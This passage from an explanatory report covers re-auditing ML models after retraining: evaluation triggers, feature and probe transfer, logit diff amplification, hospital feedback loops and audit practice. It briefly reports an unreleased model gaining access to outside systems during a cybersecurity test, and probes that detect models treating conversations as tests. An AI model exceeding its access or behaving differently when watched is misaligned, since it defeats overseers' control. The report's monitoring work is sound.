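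In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models every time effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A developer can check whether either threshold has been reached without auditing the model, but a brief round of fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour long before then.

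California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. As with planned changes under the EU AI Act, the developer's wording therefore largely determines when a new report is required. The report must cover, among other things, the model's intended uses and assessments of catastrophic risk, and a developer can write it without running an internal causal test.

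All these rules leave open which version evaluators should test. According to Mowshowitz, METR evaluated an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing that early version is a cautious way to estimate maximum ability, but it may not show what drives the released model's behaviour. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 and its earlier snapshot shows how much that can vary between versions.

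Some risks arise before release, during training and testing. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned round of reinforcement learning to strengthen its safeguards, eWeek reports in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had gained access to outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. A rule that only requires tests before release would not yet have applied to that model.

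### Whether internal findings carry over to the next version

After retraining, an internal test is harder to repeat than a test on inputs, because unit 2 of a network may now have a different function, whereas the lender's postcode index still means the same thing.

Retraining can change the result of an internal test even when the model still computes the same function. Suppose a retrained copy of the two-unit network has its units in the opposite order, so that unit 1 responds to postcode and unit 2 to income, and their weights in the score are swapped too. Every applicant gets the same score as before, but when the auditor removes unit 2, Ana's score now falls from 1 to 0.4, where it previously fell to 0.6.

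Training from scratch with a new seed can easily rearrange a network in this way. Fine-tuning starts from the old parameters, so the network's units are more likely to keep their roles. Anthropic relied on similar continuity when it trained its sparse autoencoders on one snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and used them on others. It first checked that the features reconstructed the other snapshots' activity about as accurately, with about as few features active at once. For Mythos Preview, it again trained the autoencoder on a snapshot from partway through the later stages of training, according to hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*.

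The check is useful, but the snapshots came from a single training run, so a good result does not imply that features carry over between separately trained models. The check also relies on averages. If further training taught the model a new pattern that appeared in only one prompt in a thousand, the average reconstruction error would hardly change, even if the old features did not include that pattern. Suppression had different effects in the two snapshots, which suggests that a feature can keep its meaning while its influence on behaviour changes.

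Further training can also make a probe's alarm threshold unsuitable. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, for example to warn when a model seems to be treating a conversation as a test. Suppose activity along the direction the probe measures averages 1 on ordinary prompts and 3 on tests, and the probe raises an alarm above 2. If further training shifts the averages to 2.2 and 4.2, the direction still separates the two groups as well as before, but the probe now raises an alarm on more than half of ordinary prompts if their activity is spread evenly around the average. The developer then has to reset the threshold using labelled examples from the new version.

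Anthropic tested whether the activity of four features could predict misaligned replies from the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, using ten replies to each of the 100 temptation prompts. Among replies that did not mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. The researchers used the earlier snapshot because the final model produced too few such replies. This part of the evidence about the released model therefore comes from a version that Anthropic did not release.

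Developers can avoid the problem of matching internals by comparing outputs. In a method called logit diff amplification, researchers exaggerate the difference between two versions. A logit is the raw score that a language model gives to each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. For every token, the researchers calculate

amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

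This gives the new model when α = 0, the old one when α = −1, and a model twice as far from the old one as the new one is when α = 1. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one of them starts a harmful reply. If its logit is 9 below the other's in the old model and 6 below in the new one, its probability has risen from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 400. The harmful reply might easily not appear in a few hundred test replies. With α = 1, the gap shrinks to 3 and the probability rises to about 1 in 21, so the harmful reply would almost certainly appear in the same number of replies.

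When Anthropic amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the replies mentioned tests earlier and more often. They also became blunter, probably because training had made the new model less sycophantic. The amplified model exaggerates the changes and nobody will use it, so its behaviour only suggests what to test in Sonnet 4.5 itself. The method needs the logits of both versions, which is another reason for developers to keep their old models.

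The method for finding a direction may still work after retraining even if the old direction does not. Anthropic derived four of its directions from short pairs of prompts, and a developer can run the same pairs through each new version, subtract the activities again, and repeat the suppression test with new random controls. This avoids applying an old direction to a network whose internal organisation may have changed, although the new direction may not represent exactly the same concept.

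## What to check after deployment, when decisions alter the retraining data

Developers usually judge a deployed model by comparing its predictions with what happened afterwards, but this works less well when the predictions affect what happens. For example, if a hospital model prompts staff to treat the patients it flags, successful treatment can make its predictions look wrong in the records. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, the new version may rely less on the signs that made the old one useful.

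### How a successful model can appear to fail

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients a year, and 1,000 of them show a warning sign such as falling blood pressure. Without early treatment, 400 of those 1,000 deteriorate (40 per cent), compared with 450 of the other 9,000 (5 per cent). A model learns these two rates and flags anyone with a risk above 20 per cent, so it flags everyone with the sign. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent three-quarters of the expected cases, so only 100 of the 1,000 deteriorate.

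The hospital has avoided 300 emergencies, but the model now looks much worse. The share of flagged patients who deteriorate has fallen from 40 to 10 per cent, and the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged has fallen from 47 to 18 per cent, so a manager who saw only these figures might switch the model off.

Retraining on the new records would cause similar harm. The retrained model would estimate a 10 per cent risk for patients with the sign, which is below the threshold, so it would flag nobody. If staff then stopped treating these patients early, the 300 emergencies would return. Keeping the old records in the training data only delays the problem. After three years of treatment, the emergency rate across all four years of records is 17.5 per cent, which is also below the threshold.

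A pre-release accuracy check would favour the new model, because its average squared error among last year's flagged patients is 0.09, compared with 0.18 for the old model. A causal test that switches the sign from absent to present would show the problem. The switch raises the predicted risk by 35 percentage points in the old model but by only 5 in the new one. The test doesn't use outcomes, so treatment can't distort its result. A clinician still has to work out whether the sign has become less dangerous or the hospital has become better at treating it.

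Treatment decisions were already affecting hospital records before machine learning. The asthma patients in the pneumonia data looked safe because doctors had sent them to intensive care. In *The early warning paradox*, Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) compared how well low haemoglobin and age predicted death within 24 hours at King's College Hospital in London. Low haemoglobin, which can be a sign of treatable bleeding, predicted death no better than chance, while age was a far stronger predictor. They attribute this to successful treatment, although the comparison can't rule out that most anaemia on a ward was never an emergency. A model trained on such records could rely heavily on age, which doctors can't treat, and hardly at all on a sign they can act on.

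In lending, a rejection hides the outcome instead of changing it. If version B rejects applicants because of their postcode, the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. The next training set contains few people like them, so it provides little evidence that B was wrong.

### Simulations of retraining in hospitals

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the feedback using data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems in New York and Boston. For the retraining experiment, they split intensive-care records into ten consecutive periods and trained a model on one period to predict death. They then simulated its use in the next period by changing some of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, and retrained the model with the changed records included. After each update, they set the alert threshold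 to catch 90 per cent of deaths.

In the mildest case, staff averted one in twenty of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. After one retraining, the model falsely flagged 73 of every 100 survivors (a specificity of 0.27), compared with 56 (a specificity of 0.44) for a model whose predictions had no effect on care. The AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who dies above a random survivor, was 0.74 instead of 0.82. Performance stopped falling after two or three rounds of retraining. Retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as we would expect from the hospital example.

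In the final version of the study, published in Annals of Internal Medicine in October 2023, specificity fell by 9 to 39 per cent after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

Using one model can also spoil the training data for another. In the preprint's second experiment, a hospital used a model for acute kidney injury and later trained a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to a kidney injury. When use of the kidney model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the records, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. A hospital may therefore need to re-audit a model after introducing a different one.

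Feedback from successful treatment may not explain all of these losses, which seem large for such small changes to the records. The simulations also assumed that up to 1 per cent of patients whom the model correctly rated as safe came to harm through neglect. The researchers left earlier changes to the outcomes in place when they evaluated each version, so part of the measured loss may come from scoring against altered records.

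Evidence from a working system suggests a smaller effect. In a 2025 conference poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to choose realistic settings for a retraining simulation. In the setting closest to what they observed, an alert saved the patient 10 per cent of the time. Each retraining reduced the model's AUC (the same measure as AUROC) by less than 2 per cent, but the losses accumulated.

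They propose removing flagged patients who did not deteriorate from the training data, since treatment may have saved them. In the hospital example, this would remove 900 of the 1,000 flagged patients and leave only the 100 who deteriorated, so a retrained model would put the risk for patients with the sign at 100 per cent. It would flag the right people, but its probabilities would be unreliable. Vaid and colleagues tested removing patients whose treatment followed a prediction and adding an input that records whether staff acted on one, but neither fully restored performance. They want hospitals to record when and how staff act on predictions, because without that record nobody can tell which outcomes the model influenced.

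Retraining still helps in some settings. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* covers six simulated years of predicting which emergency patients would need a bed. Retraining twice a year gave an average AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.875 for the original model. A forecast used to plan beds has little effect on who needs one, so the feedback should be weak. Scotland's tool for predicting emergency admissions is more exposed to feedback. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, family doctors could already see the previous version's scores and act on them while the new one was being developed.

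### Choosing what to monitor

To judge a model fairly, a hospital needs to know what would have happened to flagged patients without the extra treatment. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) works through the monitoring options for an algorithm that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. The clinician sees the prediction and either books a follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one. If high-risk patients usually get an appointment and the appointments help, many of them won't return, and the algorithm will appear to overestimate their risk.

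Feng and colleagues therefore define two accuracies, one that the algorithm would have if every patient received a follow-up and one that it would have if none did. To estimate them, a hospital can give more weight to patients whose follow-up decision was rare for their risk level. For example, if only 10% of high-risk patients go without a follow-up, the hospital counts each patient in that 10% ten times.

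With ordinary records, this requires two assumptions. *Positivity* means every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each option. *Conditional exchangeability* means the records include everything that affects both the clinician's choice and the outcome. Positivity becomes less plausible as the algorithm becomes more accurate, and the hospital can't verify exchangeability from its data. Choosing treatments at random, with known probabilities, guarantees both.

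| What the hospital monitors | Assumptions with ordinary records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of correct predictions, for patients rated high risk and for those rated low risk | Positivity and exchangeability | Can miss a decline in one group of patients |
| The same shares within chosen groups | Positivity and exchangeability | Needs more data at the start and a good choice of groups |
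| Whether predicted risks are too extreme for any group | Exchangeability | Harder to interpret, and can raise an alarm about a flaw that was there from the start |

For the first two, a hospital with ordinary records also has to spend time after deployment learning how clinicians choose treatments before it can start monitoring.

Feng and colleagues compared the monitoring methods on simulated patients, making the algorithm's accuracy drop suddenly after the first 500. A monitor that ignored treatment decisions was the fastest to detect a drop that affected everyone, partly because treatment had already made the algorithm look worse, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Of the methods that took treatment into account, monitoring extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the drop. Assigning treatment at random sped up detection only when the drop affected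 patients on the treatment option that clinicians rarely chose. For this algorithm, Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable to monitor extreme predictions using ordinary records.

Their procedures raise an alarm but don't estimate how far performance has fallen, as Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, object. Their preprint gives a correction for the share of flagged patients who would have deteriorated without the model:

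corrected share = observed share − (model's effect on the overall rate of deterioration / share of patients flagged)

In the hospital example, treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of every 100 flagged patients, and the hospital flags 10 per cent of all patients. Treating flagged patients therefore lowers the overall deterioration rate by 3 percentage points, an effect of −0.03. The corrected share is 0.10 − (−0.03 / 0.10) = 0.40, which is the true figure. If the hospital wrongly believed that treatment prevented deterioration in only 20 of every 100 flagged patients, it would get 0.30 and conclude that the model had got worse.

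In the simulations by Ansari and colleagues, the model never changed. When 16 per cent more of the patients received the treatment, the uncorrected share was wrong by about 65 per cent of its true value, while the corrected figures stayed close to the truth. The method works only for yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and it assumes the model affects care only through its alerts. It also needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works, which many hospitals may not have.

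The alternative is to withhold some alerts at random. If the example hospital did so for 50 of its 1,000 flagged patients, about 20 would deteriorate instead of 5. The hospital could then estimate the share of flagged patients who would deteriorate without an alert to within about 14 percentage points, but roughly 15 patients would have avoidable emergencies. This would be hard to justify once the model had become part of normal care. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) proposes reweighting the treated patients in such a trial to resemble those who would or would not have had the outcome untreated, so that an evaluation can use both the treated and untreated groups. Pooling the two groups without reweighting can lead a hospital to choose the worse of two models.

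All these methods measure how well the model predicts, not what it relies on.

### Checking each prediction for bias

*Prediction Sensitivity* (Maughan, Ngong and Near, 2022) presents a check that runs on every prediction a deployed classifier makes. The check is meant to detect violations of counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to a different demographic group.

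The developer trains a second model to predict a person's protected status, such as sex or race, from the same inputs. For each new case, the system computes both models' gradients, or responses to each input. It then multiplies the two responses for each input, ignoring signs, and adds up the products:

prediction sensitivity = sum over inputs of |response of protected-status model| × |response of classifier|

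Suppose the lender's protected-status model responds by 0.1 to income and 0.6 to the postcode index. Version A of the credit model responds by 1 to income and 0 to the index, so its prediction sensitivity is 0.1. Version B responds by 0.5 to each, which gives 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. The lender could save A's average as a baseline and send applications with much higher values to a person instead of deciding them automatically. But if it recalculated the baseline for B after retraining, 0.35 would count as normal and would no longer trigger that review.

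The method needs people's protected status during training but not afterwards, which helps lenders that can't collect it from applicants. It also needs access to the internals of both models, so outside auditors usually can't use it. Maughan and colleagues acknowledge that it can raise false alarms, because the protected-status model may pick up correlations that aren't causal. They argue that it won't miss violations if that model captures the correlations correctly, but they assume that gradients are a good measure of each input's influence. A decision tree's output stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, even when changing a person's group would change the decision.

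Maughan and colleagues tested prediction sensitivity on two public datasets. They trained a second classifier on data in which every person also appeared with the opposite protected status, and counted a prediction as unfair if the two classifiers disagreed. Prediction sensitivity separated unfair predictions from the rest with an AUC of 57 to 70 per cent on income data and 75 to 79 per cent on reoffending data. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

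Even these modest figures may overstate how well the method works. The networks' final step is a curve that is steepest at a probability of 0.5, so borderline cases tend to have large gradients. Two separately trained models are also most likely to disagree on borderline cases, whether or not bias is involved. Comparing two ordinary copies trained with different random seeds would have shown how much of the result this explains.

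### Attribution drift

A simpler monitor tracks which inputs matter most across all recent cases. Amazon Web Services documents one for SageMaker, its machine-learning platform. It computes SHAP attributions on live data, ranks the inputs by importance, and compares that ranking with the one from the training data using normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It raises an alert if the NDCG score falls below 0.90.

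The score is one sum divided by another. Both sums use the importance each input had in the training data. In the first, the inputs are in their live order, and the first input's importance is divided by log₂2, the second's by log₂3, the third's by log₂4 and so on. The second sum is calculated the same way, with the inputs in their original order. If the order hasn't changed, the score is 1.

Suppose a linear credit model has importances of 0.5 for income, 0.3 for debts, 0.2 for length of credit history and 0 for postcode. The sum for the original order is 0.5 + 0.3/1.58 + 0.2/2 + 0, or about 0.79. Two changes show how the alert can mislead:

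| What happened | New order | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stays the same, but most new applicants are retired | History, income, debts, postcode | 0.84 | Yes |
| Retraining makes postcode the second most important input | Income, postcode, debts, history | 0.93 | No |

In the first case, only the data changed. An input's importance in a linear model is its weight multiplied by its average distance from the baseline. Retired people have unusually long credit histories, so if the average distance for credit history more than triples while the others stay the same, credit history becomes more important than income. In a causal test, one more year of credit history would have the same effect as before.

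In the second case, the model has begun to rely on postcode, which it previously ignored. The score hardly changes because it uses postcode's old importance, which was zero. A lender that had promised not to use postcode should therefore set a separate limit on postcode's attribution.

### What each signal misses

Each of these measurements could serve as a re-audit trigger. They respond differently to the two events in the hospital example:

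| Signal | Treatment begins, same model | Retraining on the new outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | No alarm | No alarm |
| Performance loss | False alarm | No alarm, because the new model looks better |
| Subgroup bias in error rates | Possible false alarm, if the warning sign is more common in one group | Possible alarm, for the same reason |
| Changed attributions | No alarm | Alarm, if the monitor measures size and keeps the old baseline |

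Input drift is the quickest to measure because it doesn't require outcomes. But a test for input drift can't detect a change in the model, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, and it can raise alarms constantly on a large dataset. In every period of Ozechi's fraud data, more than half of the inputs had drifted.

A fall in performance matters more directly, but the hospital has to wait 30 days to learn who was readmitted, and a lender may wait years to learn who defaulted. Even when decisions don't alter the retraining data, checking performance can miss a change like the one from version A to version B.

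Bias measures for subgroups can reveal a decline that the overall average hides. They require data on group membership and enough people in each group, and they don't detect unfair decisions that cancel out within a group. The feedback problem can also distort them if staff act on alerts more often for some groups than for others.

Changes in attributions come closest to measuring changes in how much the model relies on each input, and tracking them doesn't require outcomes. To find out whether the data or the model caused an alarm, the lender can recompute the attributions on its saved test cases with the original baseline. If they match the old ones apart from sampling noise, the data changed. Otherwise, the model changed and the lender should run causal tests. The lender should also test any input the model is not supposed to use, even without an alarm.

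## Why many organisations have no standard explanation step

Every check described so far needs someone to run it at each retraining, and nobody seems to have counted how many organisations do this. Most of the research consists of interviews, which suggest that explanation work has become more formal but don't show how many organisations require an explanation check before release.

### What is known about practice

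The study by Bhatt and colleagues included about twenty data scientists whose teams used no explanation tools. The researchers chose them for that reason, so their number doesn't show how common such teams were. About thirty other people, from about twenty organisations, described how their organisations used explanations. None reported deploying a method that describes a model as a whole, which a lender would need to say that its scores ignore postcode. Organisations also had no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation, and sometimes treated explainability as a formality.

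*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In studies from before 2022, staff mostly improvised their explanation work, with little guidance or support. Studies since 2023 more often describe organisations that set explicit goals for explainability, assign people to it and audit models internally.

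Some organisations do have a standard step. The review cites Habiba and colleagues, whose German interviewees described formal explainability requirements from regulation, clients, risk management and internal ethics policies. The financial firms in the study by Bhatt and colleagues already audited every deployed model. But these requirements and audits do not necessarily include a causal test or a comparison with the old version.

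The evidence for a trend towards formal practice comes largely from what people told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work. Firms that let their staff talk about responsible AI probably take it more seriously than most.

*The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026) reviews 219 research papers on explanations in machine-learning operations, the work of building, releasing and maintaining models. Most concern models already in use, with much less attention to checks before deployment. Many suggest that a sudden change in an input's importance could prompt retraining, but few specify how. A team that wants to add an explanation step to its release process therefore has few published examples to copy.

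### No owner with the authority to delay a release

A failed check makes no difference if the person who ran it can't delay the release. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners often have to fit their tests into schedules and budgets set by product teams, and many describe pushback from leadership when the work would cost money or delay a launch. In two recent studies, time pressure limited practitioners to superficial tests for bias. Startups have even less capacity for such work, although staff at small firms in one study recognised its value.

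These findings cover responsible AI in general, including privacy and fairness. Explanation checks compete for the same time and money, so they probably meet the same resistance. More staff would not necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts.

Regulation may be the most effective pressure on organisations to add an explanation step. Practitioners in several studies won support for their work by presenting it as a requirement for operating in a regulated market. That argument is weaker for re-testing after retraining, because few rules clearly require it.

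### No agreed pass mark

The owner of a check also has to know what counts as failing it. In *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) point out that few regulations calling for transparency define a sufficient explanation, and that most don't specify how to evaluate one.

Specialists have the same difficulty. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people with experience of explaining models that process text, ten from industry and five from universities. Explainability was a main requirement in the work of seven, an extra feature for five, and neither for three. Eleven of the 15 said their explanation methods were not sufficient for their goals. Some complained that there were no standard measures of an explanation's quality, and that datasets with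 known correct explanations were often missing or expensive.

The 73 per cent figure is very imprecise because it comes from only 15 experts. The researchers contacted 94, of whom 14 were interested, and found one more through a referral. Even if the 15 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 89 per cent. The figure is also weak evidence about credit models, which use tables of numbers instead of text.

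Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and asked each about a recent project. Respondents could select several answers to many of the questions:

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found explanations moderately or significantly helpful | 26 | 76% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 15 | 44% |
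| Had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow | 13 | 38% |
| Did not check that explanations matched the model, or assumed they did | 8 | 24% |
| Wanted explanations in order to comply with regulations | 3 | 9% |

An explanation can help a developer find a bug without being reliable enough to decide a release, so the high share who found explanations helpful need not conflict with the dissatisfaction in the interviews. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer.

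Research has done little to supply a pass mark. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77 per cent proposed a new method, but only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. (The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them.)

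A lender can avoid much of this problem by deciding how large an effect of postcode it would accept in a causal test. It can set that limit without deciding what makes an explanation good. Because the limit is a question about lending, the lender's managers and lawyers are better placed to set it than a machine-learning researcher.

### Documentation that lags behind the model

Practitioners in the review by Deng and colleagues report that they struggle to keep documentation current when models change quickly. Teams also follow different standards, and it is often unclear who is responsible for the documentation. Suppose a bank releases a new version of its model on the first of every month and takes six weeks to write and approve the audit report. Each report is ready nearly two weeks after its version has been replaced, so the bank never has a finished report on the model it is using.

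Reducing how much reviewers have to write would help more than getting them to write faster. The pipeline can save the test results and version numbers automatically, so the reviewer only has to add the decision and the reasons for it. Some companies have made good documentation part of their employees' performance targets, which gives people a reason to do it. But practitioners in other studies worry that documentation is becoming a compliance exercise that nobody learns from.

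### Missing records and the first audit

Old model versions and their explanations are often missing. The 219 papers on machine-learning operations rarely describe systems that log explanations, even though the EU AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems. The two pilot audits by Benbouzid and colleagues are examples of an organisation's first audit without such records.

In the pilot on the calibration system, the auditors worked with the product owner, the lead machine-learning developer and the lead designer of the user interface. They proceeded in four steps:

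1. They mapped the system's life cycle and chose which parts to audit. They left out data management because it belonged to an older system that had already had substantial scrutiny.
2. For each part they chose, they inspected the documentation and established who was responsible.
3. They took a list of questions based on a European Commission self-assessment for trustworthy AI, and used a spreadsheet to filter out those that did not apply.
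4. They used the answers to identify ethical concerns and recommend remedies.

The system gave engineers a ranked list of calibrations but didn't log which ones they chose, so nobody could tell whether they were using their own judgment or just accepting the top recommendation. The auditors suggested logging the choices and, as an experiment, shuffling the list. Shuffling would be a causal test of the engineers, not the model. If they still picked whatever was at the top, its position would be driving their choice. The auditors also asked for documentation of the thresholds for acceptable performance under different conditions, because nobody can set a pass mark without those thresholds.

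The other pilot covered the vision system of GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with rehabilitation exercises and stops if a patient's face appears to show pain. A project lead, a robotics researcher and a team of ethicists took part. Researchers had already studied the project's ethics in depth, but the project did not yet have enough data and model management records for an audit of the whole system. The auditors therefore mainly identified what the project should document from then on, and suggested templates and version control.

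Both systems came from members of the consortium that developed the audit procedure. Benbouzid and colleagues don't describe a causal test of either model. Two cases can't show what a typical first audit involves, but they suggest that a team's first audit may be largely an inventory of what it has kept, and that the team should save the current version before starting anything more ambitious. Benbouzid and colleagues found that auditing late makes compliance much more expensive, because the cause of a failure is harder to trace by then.

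### Scarce skills and an experiment with a written policy

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, and more than 120 of them found that even people assigned to responsible-AI work often lacked the necessary training. In one of them, data scientists placed too much trust in charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. Specialists who do understand a result often struggle to explain it to managers and compliance staff.

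A company might respond by writing a policy that tells developers to explain their models. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach in two experiments with 194 graduate students. Most had work, internship or research experience in data science, and 29 per cent had worked in industry as data scientists or software engineers. The students were assigned about eight hours of work explaining a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. They had to explain both the system in general, for example in a handbook for nurses, and individual results, for example to patients.

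In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 124 students to six versions of a policy. Some versions were a single sentence, others added a detailed list of requirements, and the stated purpose also varied. The students assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grades. Neither the length nor the purpose made much difference. Students mostly wrote what came naturally, such as the model's accuracy, and often claimed to comply when they plainly hadn't.

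The following semester, 70 students received the detailed policy and were graded on compliance. Compliance improved on most requirements, but only 20 per cent reported which personal data the system had used, and 47 per cent described how to report misuse or harm. The explanations were hardly any clearer. The researchers judged that 86 per cent of the explanations for patients required knowledge of machine learning, down from 88 per cent in the first experiment. The policy called for an eighth-grade reading level, but only four explanations of individual results met it.

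Many students highlighted part of the eye image without saying what the highlighting meant. One printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Another objected to the task, writing that "Engineers should be spending more time working on actual systems" than on documentation. Grading helped in one respect, as more students explained how the result fitted into a patient's care, especially in the handbook for nurses.

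The two experiments differed in more than enforcement, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. The second group took the course in a different semester and was told who the readers would be, whereas the first group had to decide for itself. The researchers judged clarity themselves and did not try the explanations on nurses or patients. The students probably had no doctors to consult, unlike developers at a medical company.

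Writing for patients is also harder than reporting a test result to a colleague. The students generally used the explanation software competently, so the experiments give no reason to doubt that developers can run a causal test. But a lender that only tells its developers to "explain every new version" will probably get whatever charts their software produces. It would do better to specify the test and the reader, for example by requiring developers to tell the head of credit risk what effect the postcode index has in both versions.

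### No access to a vendor's model

There is less evidence about organisations that buy their models. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners who build on pre-trained models know less about the data behind them and have less control over it. A few recent studies describe AI development as a supply chain, in which the people who would need to cooperate on a problem may work for different companies.

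Customers can often still test a model's inputs, as Facchini did with prompts about start-up funding. This may be harder for a company that buys a finished hiring tool if the tool accepts only real applications. Before signing the contract, when it has the most bargaining power, the company could ask the vendor for a way to submit invented candidates. Customers also can't store an old version of a vendor's model, so they need to save its answers to a fixed set of cases while it is still available.

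### What one comparison costs

Computing is a minor obstacle for small models. Suppose a lender compares two versions by occlusion, using 256 saved cases, 30 inputs and one baseline. Each version scores every case once with all its inputs intact and once with each of the 30 inputs at its baseline, which makes 31 predictions per case:

256 × 31 × 2 = 15,872 predictions

If the model takes a tenth of a millisecond per prediction, the comparison takes about 1.6 seconds. A causal test that sets one suspicious input to two values in both versions adds 1,024 predictions, or about 0.1 seconds. Two hours of review at $80 an hour costs $160, far more than the computing. For small models, human review is therefore likely to be the larger cost, and the best way to save money is to give reviewers less to read.

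The lender can also compare more cases. If a change affects one applicant in 100, a random sample of 256 has about an 8 per cent chance of missing all the affected applicants. With 10,000 cases that chance is practically zero, and the comparison still takes only about a minute.

Large language models are different because each prediction costs more and an audit may need many more of them, with repeated prompts and no fixed list of 30 inputs. The table assumes prompts of 1,000 tokens and a hypothetical price of $3 per million tokens, and leaves out the cost of the replies:

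| Comparison of two versions on 256 prompts | Predictions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 passages removed in turn, one reply each | 15,872 | $48 |
| 30 passages removed in turn, 25 replies each | 396,800 | $1,190 |
| 1,000 tokens removed in turn, 25 replies each | 12,812,800 | $38,438 |

The auditor can make fewer predictions by removing whole passages instead of single tokens, but then someone has to decide where each passage begins and ends. Reviewing also takes longer if people have to read the replies. Experts interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues said their usual explanation methods became infeasible on large language models because the models were too large and complex. A developer would probably have to test a few specific suspicions instead of every part of the prompt.

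### A minimum routine

A team with no explanation step can start with the model that could do the most harm. Ramachandram and colleagues advise organisations to sort their AI applications by risk, and accept that some low-stakes ones need no explanations at all. For its first model, the team needs five things:

1. **Owner.** One named person, preferably outside the team that built the model, can delay a release. If the developers disagree, they can appeal to a named senior manager, who has to give reasons for overruling the owner.
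2. **Stored reference cases.** The team saves a few hundred cases, including some unusual ones, along with the baseline values, the current model and the code that prepares its inputs. It then reruns the saved model to check that it still works.
3. **Triggers.** The team repeats the test after every retraining, after any change to the inputs or settings, and at least once a year. For a vendor's model, a notice of change or a new version identifier is also a trigger.
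4. **Pass marks.** The team writes down a few limits before it sees the next version. The lender might require the effect of the postcode index to stay below 0.05.
5. **Record of decisions.** For each version, the team keeps the results, the decision, the name of whoever made it and the reasons.

Under this routine, version B's postcode effect of 0.5 would stop the release until the owner had looked at it. The owner might ask the developers to retrain without the postcode index, and would record the decision in a few lines. A version within all the limits would need only an automatic entry.

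A team can enforce a limit from the first day on an input that the model is not supposed to use. Other limits take longer to set because the team first needs to know how much the effects vary between ordinary retrainings. Until then, it can record those effects without using them to block a release.

These five parts follow from the obstacles, and nobody seems to have tested them together. The owner is probably the hardest to arrange, especially at a small firm where the same person builds and approves the model. That firm could give the role to whoever handles complaints or compliance, because someone who didn't build the model can still compare a number with a limit. A team that already has an owner can check its records to see how many failed versions a manager released anyway. If a manager released nearly all of them, the owner has no real authority.
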